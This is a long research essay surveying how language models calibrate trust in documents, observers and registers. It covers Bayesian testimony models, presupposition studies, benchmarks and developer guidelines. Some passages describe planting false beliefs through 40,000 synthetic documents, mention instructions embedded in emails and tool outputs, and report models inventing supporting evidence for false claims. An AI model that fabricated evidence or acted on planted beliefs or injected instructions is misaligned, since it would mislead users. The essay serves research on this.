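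Zhang and colleagues don't score the choices in the swap as right or wrong, because the evidence leaves the location open. With two possible locations, an observer who is right half the time provides no information. A reader with nothing else to go on should therefore always follow the observer with seven correct reports, as GPT-6 Sol did. But a reader might already be 90% sure from the 10:00 record that the binder is in the upper cabinet. If the better observer then says "lower", the odds of "lower" rise from 1:9 to 7:9, a probability of about 44%. If the better observer says "upper", the odds of "lower" fall to 1:63, a probability under 2%. This reader takes the observers' track records into account and still answers "upper" both times, so the swap effect is zero.

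The Qwen models probably weren't weighing the evidence carefully, because then the order of the paragraphs wouldn't have mattered. In Qwen3.5-27B, changing the order changed the choice by 43.7 points, while swapping the records changed it by only 0.7.

Recognition may also be weaker than the first column suggests. Qwen3.8-27B recognised a tie 0.3% of the time when both observers had seven correct reports, and 3% of the time when both had four. GPT-6 Sol recognised 99% of both kinds of tie and Grok 4.3 recognised all of them, and both models also used the records a great deal. Perhaps a model that has compared the records properly is more likely to use them. GPT-5.4 is some evidence against this, since it correctly stated an individual observer's number of correct reports 95% of the time and still gave the records little weight.

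### Telling the model what to weigh

Zhang and colleagues next tried to increase the records' influence on three Qwen models without adding evidence. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Listing the same facts by source instead of in a paragraph made no clear further difference.

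They then added a general principle to the list, which was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the evidence, whether reports were independent, and when the events happened. This raised the swap effect by another 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B, to about 65 in both. In Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below one point throughout, although the principle made the model respond more to independent evidence.

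So the two larger models had the information and could use it when told to, which shows that a weak response to a source's record isn't a fixed limit on what these models can do. Their judgment didn't necessarily improve, because the principle named the features that the researchers were measuring, and a model that follows instructions will give more weight to whatever its instructions mention.

It is harder to explain why a model would leave such information unused, or notice a false claim and let it stand. The model may have learned to leave side points unchallenged, may treat the text as something the user wants it to assume, or may have come to believe the claim.

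### Letting a side point pass

People take a great deal for granted in conversation. "She regrets drinking the milk", "She doesn't regret drinking the milk" and "Does she regret drinking the milk?" all assume that she drank it. Linguists call such an assumption a *presupposition*. Its hallmark, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), is that it remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question.

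The philosopher Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explains presuppositions through the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. If Bob didn't know that Alice had a sister, he will normally just add this to what they both take for granted. David Lewis, another philosopher, named this *accommodation*. It happens "quietly and without fuss", as von Fintel (2008) puts it in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*

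Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron note in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?* that surprising or controversial information is harder to accommodate. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) give an example in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*: a listener will let "I have to take my dog to the vet" pass more easily than the same sentence about a penguin.

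A related idea is *at-issueness*, which is whether content is the main point of what someone says or only background or an aside. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", the main point is that the librarian is famous, so someone who replies "No, that's not true" will seem to be denying the fame. *No, they did not* (2022) cites an experiment in which people choosing among such replies picked one aimed at the main point 73.9% of the time and one aimed at the aside 26.1% of the time. It is more natural to object to the aside by first signalling a digression, with something like "Hey, wait a minute".

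If models have learned these habits, they may leave a false claim unchallenged because it isn't what the conversation is about. When a user asks for a follow-up schedule based on the discharge note, the request is mainly about dates. Objecting to the advice about milk would be off topic, even though the same model would reject that advice if asked about it directly.

Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, tested whether models distinguish a sentence's main point from an aside. They split sentences like the one about the librarian into two statements, such as "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous", and collected the most probable replies to each from ten small models. They then calculated how probable each model rated those replies after the full sentence, and repeated this with "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both halves are the main point. The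 models favoured replies about the fame more strongly when the pasta was an aside, by an estimated difference of about 14 percentage points. The difference was larger in models trained to follow instructions.

In a second experiment, the replies began with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute!" Kim and Misra report that the second opening weakened the preference for the main point, but only when the sentence contained an aside. The effect was small, about 6 points, and the published coefficient, read as labelled, has the opposite sign from what this description implies. Even after "Hey, wait a minute!", models generally kept to the main point. The sentences were harmless remarks about strangers that the models had no reason to think false. The study is evidence that models have picked up part of the conversational habit, but it can't show that the habit makes them pass over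 falsehoods.

Sieker and colleagues tested models with 1,104 German questions that falsely assumed a politician had been at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented that its co-leader had held a language course at a conference of the centre-right CDU. GPT-4o went along with the false assumption in 10% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 50% and Mistral-7B in 92%. These models are old, and two of them are small. People would probably object to such odd claims, so the high rates don't look much like the human habit of accepting a speaker's assumptions to keep a conversation going. Some of the failures may be due to a lack of knowledge about German politics.

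Stronger wording also makes models more likely to go along with a claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions with five degrees of presupposition. For the milk, the weakest would be a neutral question about whether it helps, a stronger one would mention evidence that it does, and the strongest would demand a report with citations showing that it does. Models agreed more often as the wording got stronger, whether the claim was true or false. Models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims overall, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded a report.

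Letting assumptions pass is often right, because most of them are true. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) examined several methods for making models reject false presuppositions. The methods consistently reduced accuracy on questions whose presuppositions were true, mainly because the fact-checking step rejected whatever it couldn't verify. With a realistic mix of questions, the models gave fewer correct answers overall.

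Accommodation explains much less about the binder. The two observers disagree, so any answer the model gives must contradict one of them, and it can use their records without interrupting anyone. At most, the histories could count as background information until the researchers restated them beside the question.

### Treating the text as a premise

A person can also accept a claim for the sake of a task without believing it. A student who solves a physics problem about a frictionless surface hasn't formed a false belief about surfaces. In Stalnaker's account, an assumption can temporarily join the common ground, and even a pretence can belong to it if everyone recognises it as one.

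Models get a lot of practice with such tasks, because users ask them to summarise a document, continue a story, or answer from a given passage alone. A model might therefore read "Write a home-care plan from this note" as an instruction to take the note as correct. It would then include the milk, just as it would keep a dragon in a fairy tale. Unlike in accommodation, making a claim the main point would not make the model more likely to question it. Even if the user asked only about the milk, a model that took the note as a stipulation would still answer as if the note were correct.

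Some of the results on strongly worded questions may arise because the model takes arguing for the claim to be its job, as a debating student does when assigned a side. Two of the five degrees of presupposition asked for a piece of writing in support of the claim. But the user may read the result as the model's considered view. Accepting a premise for the sake of argument also doesn't require inventing studies to support it, yet Sathyanathan and colleagues found invented evidence in 12% of a sample of 240 failures by two open models, almost always in response to requests for writing.

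The premise explanation also fits some of the binder experiment, since the instructions told models to use "only the supplied fictional case". A model that obeyed would have no reason to doubt the case as a whole. But the observers' records are part of that case, so the instruction gives no reason to ignore them. Neither explanation accounts well for Qwen3.8-27B, which named the better observer but never used that information. A simpler possibility is that the model can answer a question about the records but doesn't connect them with a question about the binder unless the prompt does.

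An AI agent that orders the milk does the same harm whether it believes the advice or only adopts it as a premise.

### Coming to believe the claim

The remaining explanation is that reading the text changes what the model takes to be true. If so, the text's claim should affect the model's answers in other tasks, and the model should present the claim as its own knowledge and defend it when challenged. A model that is only playing along should tend to mention where the claim came from and drop it when the user stops assuming it.

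Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide useful evidence in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, although their aim was to train a model to believe any fact placed in its prompt, so that researchers could study how it behaves under false beliefs. To measure the effect of this training, they first tested the model, Qwen3-8B, without it. They put a false statement in the developer's standing instructions and labelled it as a fact. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the statement without repeating it, such as planning a trip to Canada's capital.

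When the untrained model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. In another test with 80 facts, it followed the false fact in 30% of its responses, and in 8% it did so without naming the prompt. This suggests that the model was using the information it was given more than it was forming a new belief. However, a response counted as naming the prompt even if it did so only in the model's written reasoning, so a user who sees only the final answer could still read the false claim as a plain statement of fact.

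The researchers also asked the model whether the statement was accurate and then challenged its answer twice. The model asserted the false fact at first and maintained it through both challenges in only two of 320 conversations (0.6%). This figure doesn't show how readily the model gives in to pressure, because the 320 include conversations in which it rejected the fact immediately.

### What the model's internal state can show

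Behaviour alone can't settle whether a model believes something, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined Qwen3-8B's internal numbers, called activations. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words the model's state partway through processing would lead it toward. They took the top ten words at each point and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese words for falsehood or confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken".

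Just after the model read a false fact, an average of 0.534 of the ten words were on the list, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. So labeling the false statement a fact didn't stop the model from registering that something was wrong. With a separate set of false statements, the average was 1.46 with the label and 1.74 without it, so the label may have weakened the signal a little.

This is good evidence that Qwen3-8B distinguishes many false statements from true ones as it reads them, but showing that this distinction controls its answer would take an intervention such as causal tracing. The words on the list are also only a rough guide to what the model represents. Some mean confusion or contradiction, so part of the signal may be a response to a statement's oddness rather than its falsehood.

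A low count is even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model accepts the statement as true, that it has no view, or that it represents the doubt in a way that these words don't capture. An average can also hide false facts that the model accepted. Many of the false facts in the experiment were blatant, but an invented line in a discharge note may be plausible enough to produce no signal.

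Sutradhar and Roger obtained these readings from a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A more capable model has probably learned more facts that could contradict a false claim, but it may also be better at working within a premise. The results make belief an unlikely explanation when a small model repeats an obvious falsehood, but belief remains a possible explanation when the claim is plausible and the model has no firm knowledge about it.

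A model could also come to believe a false claim while reasoning about it. In 57% of the 240 failures that Sathyanathan and colleagues examined, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but supported the false claim anyway. In most of those cases, it made small factual errors while gathering support, built on them, and reached a confident conclusion without returning to its earlier doubt. A model looking for support to please the user could produce the same reasoning, so this pattern doesn't establish that the model believed the claim either.

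### Tests that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about what the model will do after small changes to the conversation. The table lists these predictions for the milk advice, assuming the model rejects it in a fresh conversation.

| Change | If it lets side points pass | If it treats the note as a premise | If it has come to believe the note |
|---|---|---|---|
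| The user asks about the milk itself | More objections | Little change | Little change |
| The reply has to start with "Wait a minute" | More objections | Little change | Little change |
| The user says the note may contain errors | Little change | More objections | Little change at first |
| The user asks what the model itself thinks of the milk | Rejects the advice | Rejects the advice | Defends the advice |

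Each test needs a matching note with sound advice. "Wait a minute" makes an objection the natural way to continue, so a model might object to good advice as often as to bad advice. The predictions also overlap in practice, because asking directly whether milk will help makes that the main point and also signals that the note is open to question.

Existing results don't clearly favour one explanation. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models objected more weakly to a false statement when the user asked for study material. This could be because the statement had become a side point or because the models took it as the premise of the request. A version where the user asks for study material but adds "I don't know whether this is right" would help tell these apart, because it removes the premise while keeping the request as the main point.

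## What calibrated trust would be

Judging whether a model is too trusting or too sceptical requires a standard for how much a text should change the model's answer. Philosophers who study testimony have built such standards on Bayes's rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a probability. A reader who follows these standards revises belief in the claim and trust in the source together.

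### A source that is either reliable or random

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003. In this model, the reader doesn't know whether the source is reliable. A reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with a fixed probability, whether or not it is true.

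Let $h$ be the reader's belief in the claim beforehand, $t$ the reader's trust (the probability that the source is reliable), and $a$ the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim. Bayes's rule then gives

$$\text{belief after the report} = \frac{h\,[t+(1-t)a]}{h\,[t+(1-t)a]+(1-h)(1-t)a}$$

Suppose a reader gives cold milk a 30% chance of helping an inflamed gullet, and an unreliable source would recommend it half the time. The table shows how a recommendation affects the reader's estimate at three levels of trust.

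| Trust in the source | Chance of the recommendation if milk helps | Chance if it doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The top row could be a text of unknown origin. If the text reads like a real discharge note and this raises the reader's trust to 0.8, belief rises to 0.79. If the reader then finds an impossible statistic in it and trust drops to 0.02, belief returns to about where it started.

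The recommendation also changes the reader's trust in the source to $ht/[ht+(1-t)a]$. In the top row, trust falls from 0.4 to 0.29 because the reader thought the claim improbable. Trust rises only if the reader already considered the claim more likely than $a$. A reader who gave milk a 1% chance would end with about 2% belief in the milk and 1% trust in the source, much like the listener who dismisses the drunk's report of a white elephant.

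Real sources are neither perfect nor random, but Merdes and colleagues defend the assumption as a minimal picture of a stranger, since a reader usually doesn't know how an unreliable source arrives at its statements. A reader who does know something about this can use it to set $a$. An unreliable dairy company would recommend milk every time, so $a$ is 1, and with trust at 0.4 belief rises only to 0.42.

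The account also covers several sources. Under the formula in Haenni and Hartmann (2005), *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, two independent recommendations from sources with trust 0.4 each raise belief from 0.30 to 0.70. If one source recommends milk and the other advises against it, belief stays at 0.30. A second copy of one recommendation adds nothing, because the formula applies only to sources that reach their statements independently.

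### What a discredited report is worth

A discredited report should neither raise nor lower belief in its claim. Whether milk soothes an inflamed esophagus, for example, doesn't depend on whether the person recommending it is a fraud. In the bottom row of the table, belief therefore returns to roughly 0.30 and doesn't fall below it.

Haenni and Hartmann also discuss sources that either tell the truth or purposely lie, and the result for an untrustworthy source is then very different. If the reader gives such a source a 2% chance of being truthful, its recommendation cuts belief in the milk from 30% to below 1%. A consistent liar is as informative as an honest expert, because the reader can believe the opposite of what the liar says.

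Readers are probably better off assuming that consistent liars are rare. Merdes and colleagues point out that ruling them out entirely can make beliefs more accurate, because the reader then never mistakes an ordinary source for a liar. They compare Bovens and Hartmann's account with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can be anything from always truthful to always lying. Suppose a reader in Olsson's account thinks a recommendation of milk has a 30% chance of being right, and considers every degree of honesty equally likely. The first recommendation leaves that belief at 30% but lowers the reader's trust in the source, because the claim seemed improbable. When the source repeats the recommendation, belief falls to 25%, because the reader now treats the source's word as evidence against the milk. This happens only because the source disagreed with the reader's starting belief.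 Merdes and colleagues object that a reader's starting beliefs can then decide whether a report supports a claim or undermines it. A language model that rejected whatever a disreputable website asserted would have the same problem.

How far an impossible statistic should lower trust depends on how much more often unreliable sources print one than reliable sources do. For trust to fall from 0.8 to 0.02, they would have to do so about 200 times as often. Good analysts also make typing errors, so the ratio may be smaller. If it is only ten to one, trust falls to 0.29, and belief in the claim ends at 0.44.

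Pradhan and Goley's standard was that an analyst who gives an impossible interval should get no more credit than one who gives no interval. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 roughly met this standard in the investment scenario. The standard is reasonable if the interval was a mistake, but a reader who concludes that the analyst made it up should also doubt the analyst's description of the method.

### Whether register is evidence

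The case against trusting a text for its register can be put in five steps:

1. A text should raise belief in a claim only as far as it provides evidence for the claim.
2. A writer can put any claim into expert register without making it true.
3. So register is no evidence for the claim.
4. Some models believe a claim more when it comes in expert register.
5. So those models believe it more without evidence, which is a failure of vigilance.

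The experiments on style give step 4 only mixed support, but the weakest part of the argument is the move from step 2 to step 3. A patient can fake a fever by heating a thermometer in a cup of tea, but a high reading is still good evidence of fever because few patients do this. Similarly, a clinical register is evidence of reliability if reliable sources use it more often than unreliable ones. To raise trust from 0.4 to 0.8, it has to be six times as common among reliable sources as among unreliable ones.

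How often expert-sounding text is reliable depends on who writes it. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 medical texts, of which 400 come from reliable sources. Doctors wrote most of those 400, and 360 of them are in expert register. Only 90 of the 600 unreliable texts sound expert, because most of their writers don't know how to write that way. So 360 of the 450 expert-sounding texts, or 80%, are reliable. A reader who trusts them at 0.8 is calibrated, and one who ignores register wastes information. If models learned from text like this, it made sense for them to learn to rely on register, as Unkelbach's participants learned to rely on ease of reading.

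Now suppose a forger adds ten fake discharge notes that recommend cold milk. Expert-sounding texts are still 78% reliable overall, but if only one other text in the collection recommends the milk, the forger wrote ten of the eleven that do. The overall figure is the wrong one to use, because a forger chooses the claim as well as the style. A reader who thinks the milk advice has a 1% chance of being right has some protection, since one of these notes would raise that to only about 8%. A reader who starts at 30% would end at 78%. Forgers therefore do best with claims their readers have no firm view on.

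In the last version, expert prose takes no effort to produce, and 540 of the 600 unreliable texts are in expert register too. Of the 900 expert-sounding texts, 360 are reliable, or 40%, the same share as in the whole collection. Register therefore doesn't help the reader judge reliability, and a recommendation in perfect clinical style should raise belief to 0.50 instead of 0.79.

Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that chatbots have brought readers close to this situation. A person usually needs knowledge to write fluently about a technical subject, but a language model is equally fluent whether or not its statements are correct. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it isn't evidence of knowledge as it would be in a human writer.

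People have long known how to discount statements that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's claim to sell the best product. Maynard thinks fluent machine text is harder to discount because it looks as if it took effort. It also comes without an obvious motive and responds to the reader's question, which would be a sign of care in a person.

Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and allows that people may learn to discount machine fluency as they learned to discount advertising. The paper is about people reading chatbots, but a language model that reads web pages has a similar problem if it learned how far to trust expert prose from text written before chatbots were common. One objection is that a sign can be easy to produce and still be informative. If chatbots wrote most of the fluent medical text and were right 80% of the time, fluent text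 would deserve a trust of 0.8 however easy it was to produce. Register is uninformative only if it is equally common in reliable and unreliable texts.

So trusting a text for its register is defensible in a collection of honest texts, but not once anyone can produce the style effortlessly. Even among honest texts, this defence doesn't excuse a model that overlooks a visible flaw. A reader who ends at 0.79 both with and without the impossible statistic has made a mistake in all three versions, because they failed to use good evidence about the source.

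### The cost of too much doubt

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, defines calibrated vigilance as scrutinizing a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. Readers who scrutinize too little take on the source's errors, and those who scrutinize too much repeat the source's work by re-examining sound claims.

One way to compare these costs is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone states and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose the recommendations in a hospital's notes are right 80% of the time. A reader who is certain of every recommendation scores 0 on the true ones and 1 on the false ones, an average of 0.20. A reader who doubts everything equally and always says 50% scores 0.25. The calibrated reader says 80% and scores

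$$0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

By this measure, complete doubt is worse than complete credulity.

The doubter's errors also cause practical problems. If a chatbot passes on only advice it is at least 70% sure of, the doubter withholds 80 sound recommendations out of every 100 in order to block 20 bad ones. This could be worthwhile if a bad recommendation does more than four times as much harm as a sound one does good. But the calibrated reader can also withhold advice in that case, without understating its confidence.

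Kubsch uses two terms from signal detection theory to separate two ways of being miscalibrated. *Sensitivity* is how well a reader tells sound claims from unsound ones. The *criterion* is how much trust the reader extends in general. Telling a model to be sceptical can shift the criterion without improving sensitivity, as Pradhan and Goley's instruction to verify statistics did for Sonnet. Selective discernment requires greater sensitivity.

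Kubsch would also judge readers by their evidence, not by whether they turn out to be right. A model with no information about milk isn't at fault for believing a hospital note that gives no reason for doubt. This standard is fair, and experiments that score models only on the truth of their answers don't apply it. Kubsch adds that a reader who trusts an answer because it sounded confident is uncalibrated even if the answer is right. That is too strict for a collection of honest texts, where how a text sounds is part of the evidence.

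### Measuring the weight of evidence

A change in probability is a poor measure of how strongly a text affects a reader, because readers who give the same evidence the same credit can move by different amounts depending on where they start. The recommendation from a source with trust 0.8 is nine times as likely if milk helps as if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by nine. A reader who starts at 30% goes to 79%, a rise of 49 percentage points, while one who starts at 1% goes to 8% and one who starts at 90% goes to 99%.

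The *weight of evidence* puts these changes on one scale. It is the change in the logarithm of the odds:

$$w = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Taking the logarithm to base 10 and multiplying it by ten gives the weight in decibans. The recommendation weighs 9.5 decibans at a trust of 0.8, 3.7 at 0.4, and 0.2 after the impossible statistic. Weights from independent sources add up, so two such recommendations at a trust of 0.4 together weigh 7.4 decibans.

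This measure would help in the binder experiment, where a choice between two cabinets can hide the influence of the observers' records. If the experimenters asked for a probability before and after each report, they could tell from the weight whether the records had any effect.

### A benchmark built on real findings

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses weight of evidence to test models on published biology. Each test item is a hypothesis, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The researchers hold back the experiment that tests the hypothesis and show the model up to 16 other results. Some are closely related, such as the same drug's effect in other cells, and others are irrelevant. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The test set has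 2,000 items in each of three areas: drug effects, genes that cancer cells need to grow, and genetic variants linked to human traits.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. Given one that the held-back experiment supported and one that it didn't, they assigned the higher probability to the supported one about 74% and 75% of the time, respectively. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

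That result may be unfair to the models. The researchers selected hypotheses so that half were true, but in the original drug data only about 9% of measurements show a significant effect, and the figure for genes that cancer cells need is similar. A well-informed model would therefore start with a low probability in those two areas. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

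The results on weight of evidence are more convincing, because Igoe and colleagues compared updates that started from similar beliefs. They checked whether an update of a given size went with an equal change in the odds that the hypothesis was true, and summarised the match as a slope. A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average, and a lower slope means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. When that model multiplied its odds by ten, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes between 0.13 and 0.89.

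A low slope can mean that a model gave the evidence too much weight, but random variation in its stated probability from one answer to the next also lowers the slope, because some updates then reflect nothing in the evidence. Users shouldn't rely on those updates either, but the problem needs a different remedy. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers would help to distinguish the two problems.

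The 0.89 comes from a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. Another trained version had the best Brier score, 0.177, and ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time, but its slope was only 0.41. So a model can give good forecasts overall and still overreact to single results.

The models also weighted results differently than experts did. In the drug experiments, they all gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to measurements of the gene in question.

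When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept an appropriate scale of probabilities (what Kubsch calls the criterion) but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses (the sensitivity). The criterion may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true.

The benchmark tests how models weigh honest evidence, since all its results are real and come as short structured summaries. Igoe and colleagues suggest using the same method to test how models weigh missing details, conflicts of interest and institutional affiliations. The method would also work for register. If expert register raises trust from 0.4 to 0.8, it should add about 6 decibans to a recommendation, but if it is equally common in reliable and unreliable texts, it should add none. An experimenter could measure how many decibans expert register adds for a given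 model, and how many an impossible statistic subtracts.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), cover part of this. Documents, search results and tool outputs count as "conversational inputs", which Claude should evaluate with good judgment. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat the instructions as information about the email, not as commands.

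Anthropic also wants Claude to consider what users are ultimately trying to achieve. When Claude fixes one bug in a program, it should point out others it notices. By the same reasoning, it should point out that the note's advice about milk is bad, even when a user asks only for a summary.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI's own rules first, followed by those of developers and users. Tool outputs and quoted text have "No Authority", so a model should ignore instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. This ranking covers whose instructions a model follows, but not whose claims it believes. An agent arranging a patient's home care could order the milk because it thought the note's advice was sound, without obeying any instruction in the note.

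Other OpenAI guidance deals more directly with belief. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. By that standard, a user who pastes in a note and asks for a care plan hasn't told the model to assume the note is correct. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

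OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and doesn't claim that its models already meet it. Anthropic's guideline on websites depends on an ability that models may lack. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested hardly took a news site's reliability into account, though those models are older than the constitution.

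## What training could teach a model to check

Whether a model can learn the ability these guidelines assume depends on what its training rewards. Pretraining rewards predicting the next word, so noticing an error helps only if the text that follows corrects or mentions the error, and it usually doesn't. A published report with an impossible confidence interval normally goes on to discuss the interval as if it were correct, because nobody noticed the mistake. A model that expected a retraction would predict that discussion less accurately. Recognizing a text's register, however, helps with prediction in almost every sentence.

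### When checking pays

Later training can reward judgments of validity directly, but even that may not teach a model to check. Suppose a developer trains a model to say whether the numbers in formal reports are valid, and they are valid in 95% of the reports. A model that trusts every report is right 95% of the time. A model that does the arithmetic and correctly judges 90% of both valid and invalid reports is right only 90% of the time, so training would push it away from checking.

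Now suppose the developer uses both formal reports and casual messages, and makes half of the numbers in each type of text invalid. A model that trusts everything scores 50%, and so does one that trusts the formal texts and rejects the casual ones. The model that does the arithmetic still scores 90%.

The earlier condition for human listeners applies here too, with equal stakes and no cost of effort. If $v$ is the share of valid texts, and $d$ and $f$ are again the shares of invalid and valid ones that checking rejects, checking beats trusting everything when

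$$d\,(1-v) > f\,v$$

When $v$ is 0.95, checking has to catch invalid texts at more than 19 times the rate at which it rejects valid ones, but when $v$ is 0.5, the first rate only has to be higher than the second.

A model trained on balanced data may come to expect that half of all real reports are wrong, and the developer would have to correct that expectation afterwards without weakening the model's ability to check claims. Still, the example suggests why OLMo hardly learned to notice impossible numbers at any stage of its training. Unkelbach's participants stopped trusting easily read statements once ease of reading became a sign that a statement was false. A model likewise needs training data in which the sign it has relied on no longer indicates truth.

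### Whether models learn which sources are reliable

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model can learn to trust a source without anyone rewarding it for doing so. They chose 4,000 famous people and gave most of them random strings as aliases, then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

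In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and question-answer pairs, which appeared as separate texts. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" was a tag that marked the source, and the rest meant that xyz stood for Cleopatra. A question about what xyz did would then have the answer "Queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while definitions with the other tag never did. Both tags were meaningless strings, so the model could learn which one to trust only from this pattern.

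The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, under the same two tags. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, but when the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model answered better on average, over 20 runs, for those with the reliable tag. They call the differences "small but significant". The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters.

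The most useful result on register comes from a variation in which the tags were not fully reliable. When definitions with the good tag were true for 95% of people and those with the bad tag were false for 95%, the model adopted false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted those false definitions. When half the definitions with each tag were true, the model ignored the tags and went by whether a definition fitted the answers. This is close to what the example with formal reports predicts.

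Oddly, when the researchers in the same experiment asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The first stage may therefore have taught the model to discount a bad source more than to favour a good one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have an explanation for the result, and the order reversed when they merged the two stages.

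These results concern what a model learns during training, but a discharge note appears in the context. The researchers also put each definition directly before the question. The model learned to rely on definitions with the good tag and ignore those with the bad one, including with new aliases. So training can teach a small model to use a sign of reliability in its context, at least when the sign is one fixed string and the data are artificial.

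### Forty thousand documents about cake

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for a similar effect with more realistic documents and mostly didn't find it. They tried to give models false beliefs, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each false claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages.

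To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The model believed the false facts about equally in all three versions. Replacing technical language with lay language did lower belief on some tests, but this is weak evidence that register matters, because the rewriting also made many documents more generic and the drop was clearest on a test that confronted the model with highly technical text.

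Other changes mattered much more. Starting from poor drafts, the researchers raised belief substantially by making the documents agree with each other about the false fact and state it more directly. Removing obvious signs of fakery, such as unfilled placeholders for names, helped much less. Plausibility also mattered. The probability the model gave a false fact before training predicted fairly well how firmly the model would believe it afterwards, and beliefs such as an inverse cube law of gravity were fragile. In the terms of epistemic vigilance, the model was somewhat sensitive to content but hardly at all to source.

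The two studies' findings can both be correct. In the tag experiment, the questions and answers showed which source was reliable. In the cake documents, nothing showed that famous institutions were right more often than invented ones, so the model had only what it had learned about them in pretraining.

The number of documents may also have hidden an effect. A Bayesian reader who trusts a source at only 0.02 multiplies the odds of its claim by about 1.04 after each report, so 200 independent reports would multiply the odds by nearly 3,000. Fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating, and all the cake documents came from one program, but the calculation shows that a difference in trust can matter very little when 40,000 documents agree. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically emerges between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Repeating the credibility test in that range, or with reputable and disreputable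 documents that contradict each other, would be more informative.

### Labels of credibility

If models don't judge sources well, other software could do it and attach a label to each document. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to use the labels "high", "medium" and "low". They used about 15,000 examples with labelled documents. For each example, GPT-3.5 had written an explanation of the correct answer that took the labels into account.

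In one test, at least half of the news articles supplied with each question were fake. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.20 without labels, 0.32 with labels and 0.61 after the training. On questions that needed recent news, it scored 0.60, 0.68 and 0.84. The training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question, while the test labels could also reflect its age or source, so the model had learned to use labels more broadly than it was trained to.

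Pan and colleagues say that even ChatGPT had limited sensitivity to the labels without training, but its score on the fake-news questions rose from 0.23 to 0.41 when it was given them. A larger problem is that the researchers had produced the fake articles themselves and labelled them unreliable, so the labels gave away which articles to ignore. A real system doesn't have that information. *CrEst* (2025) instead estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other retrieved documents. This fails if most of them are unreliable, and five rewrites of a mistaken press release would presumably agree with each other.

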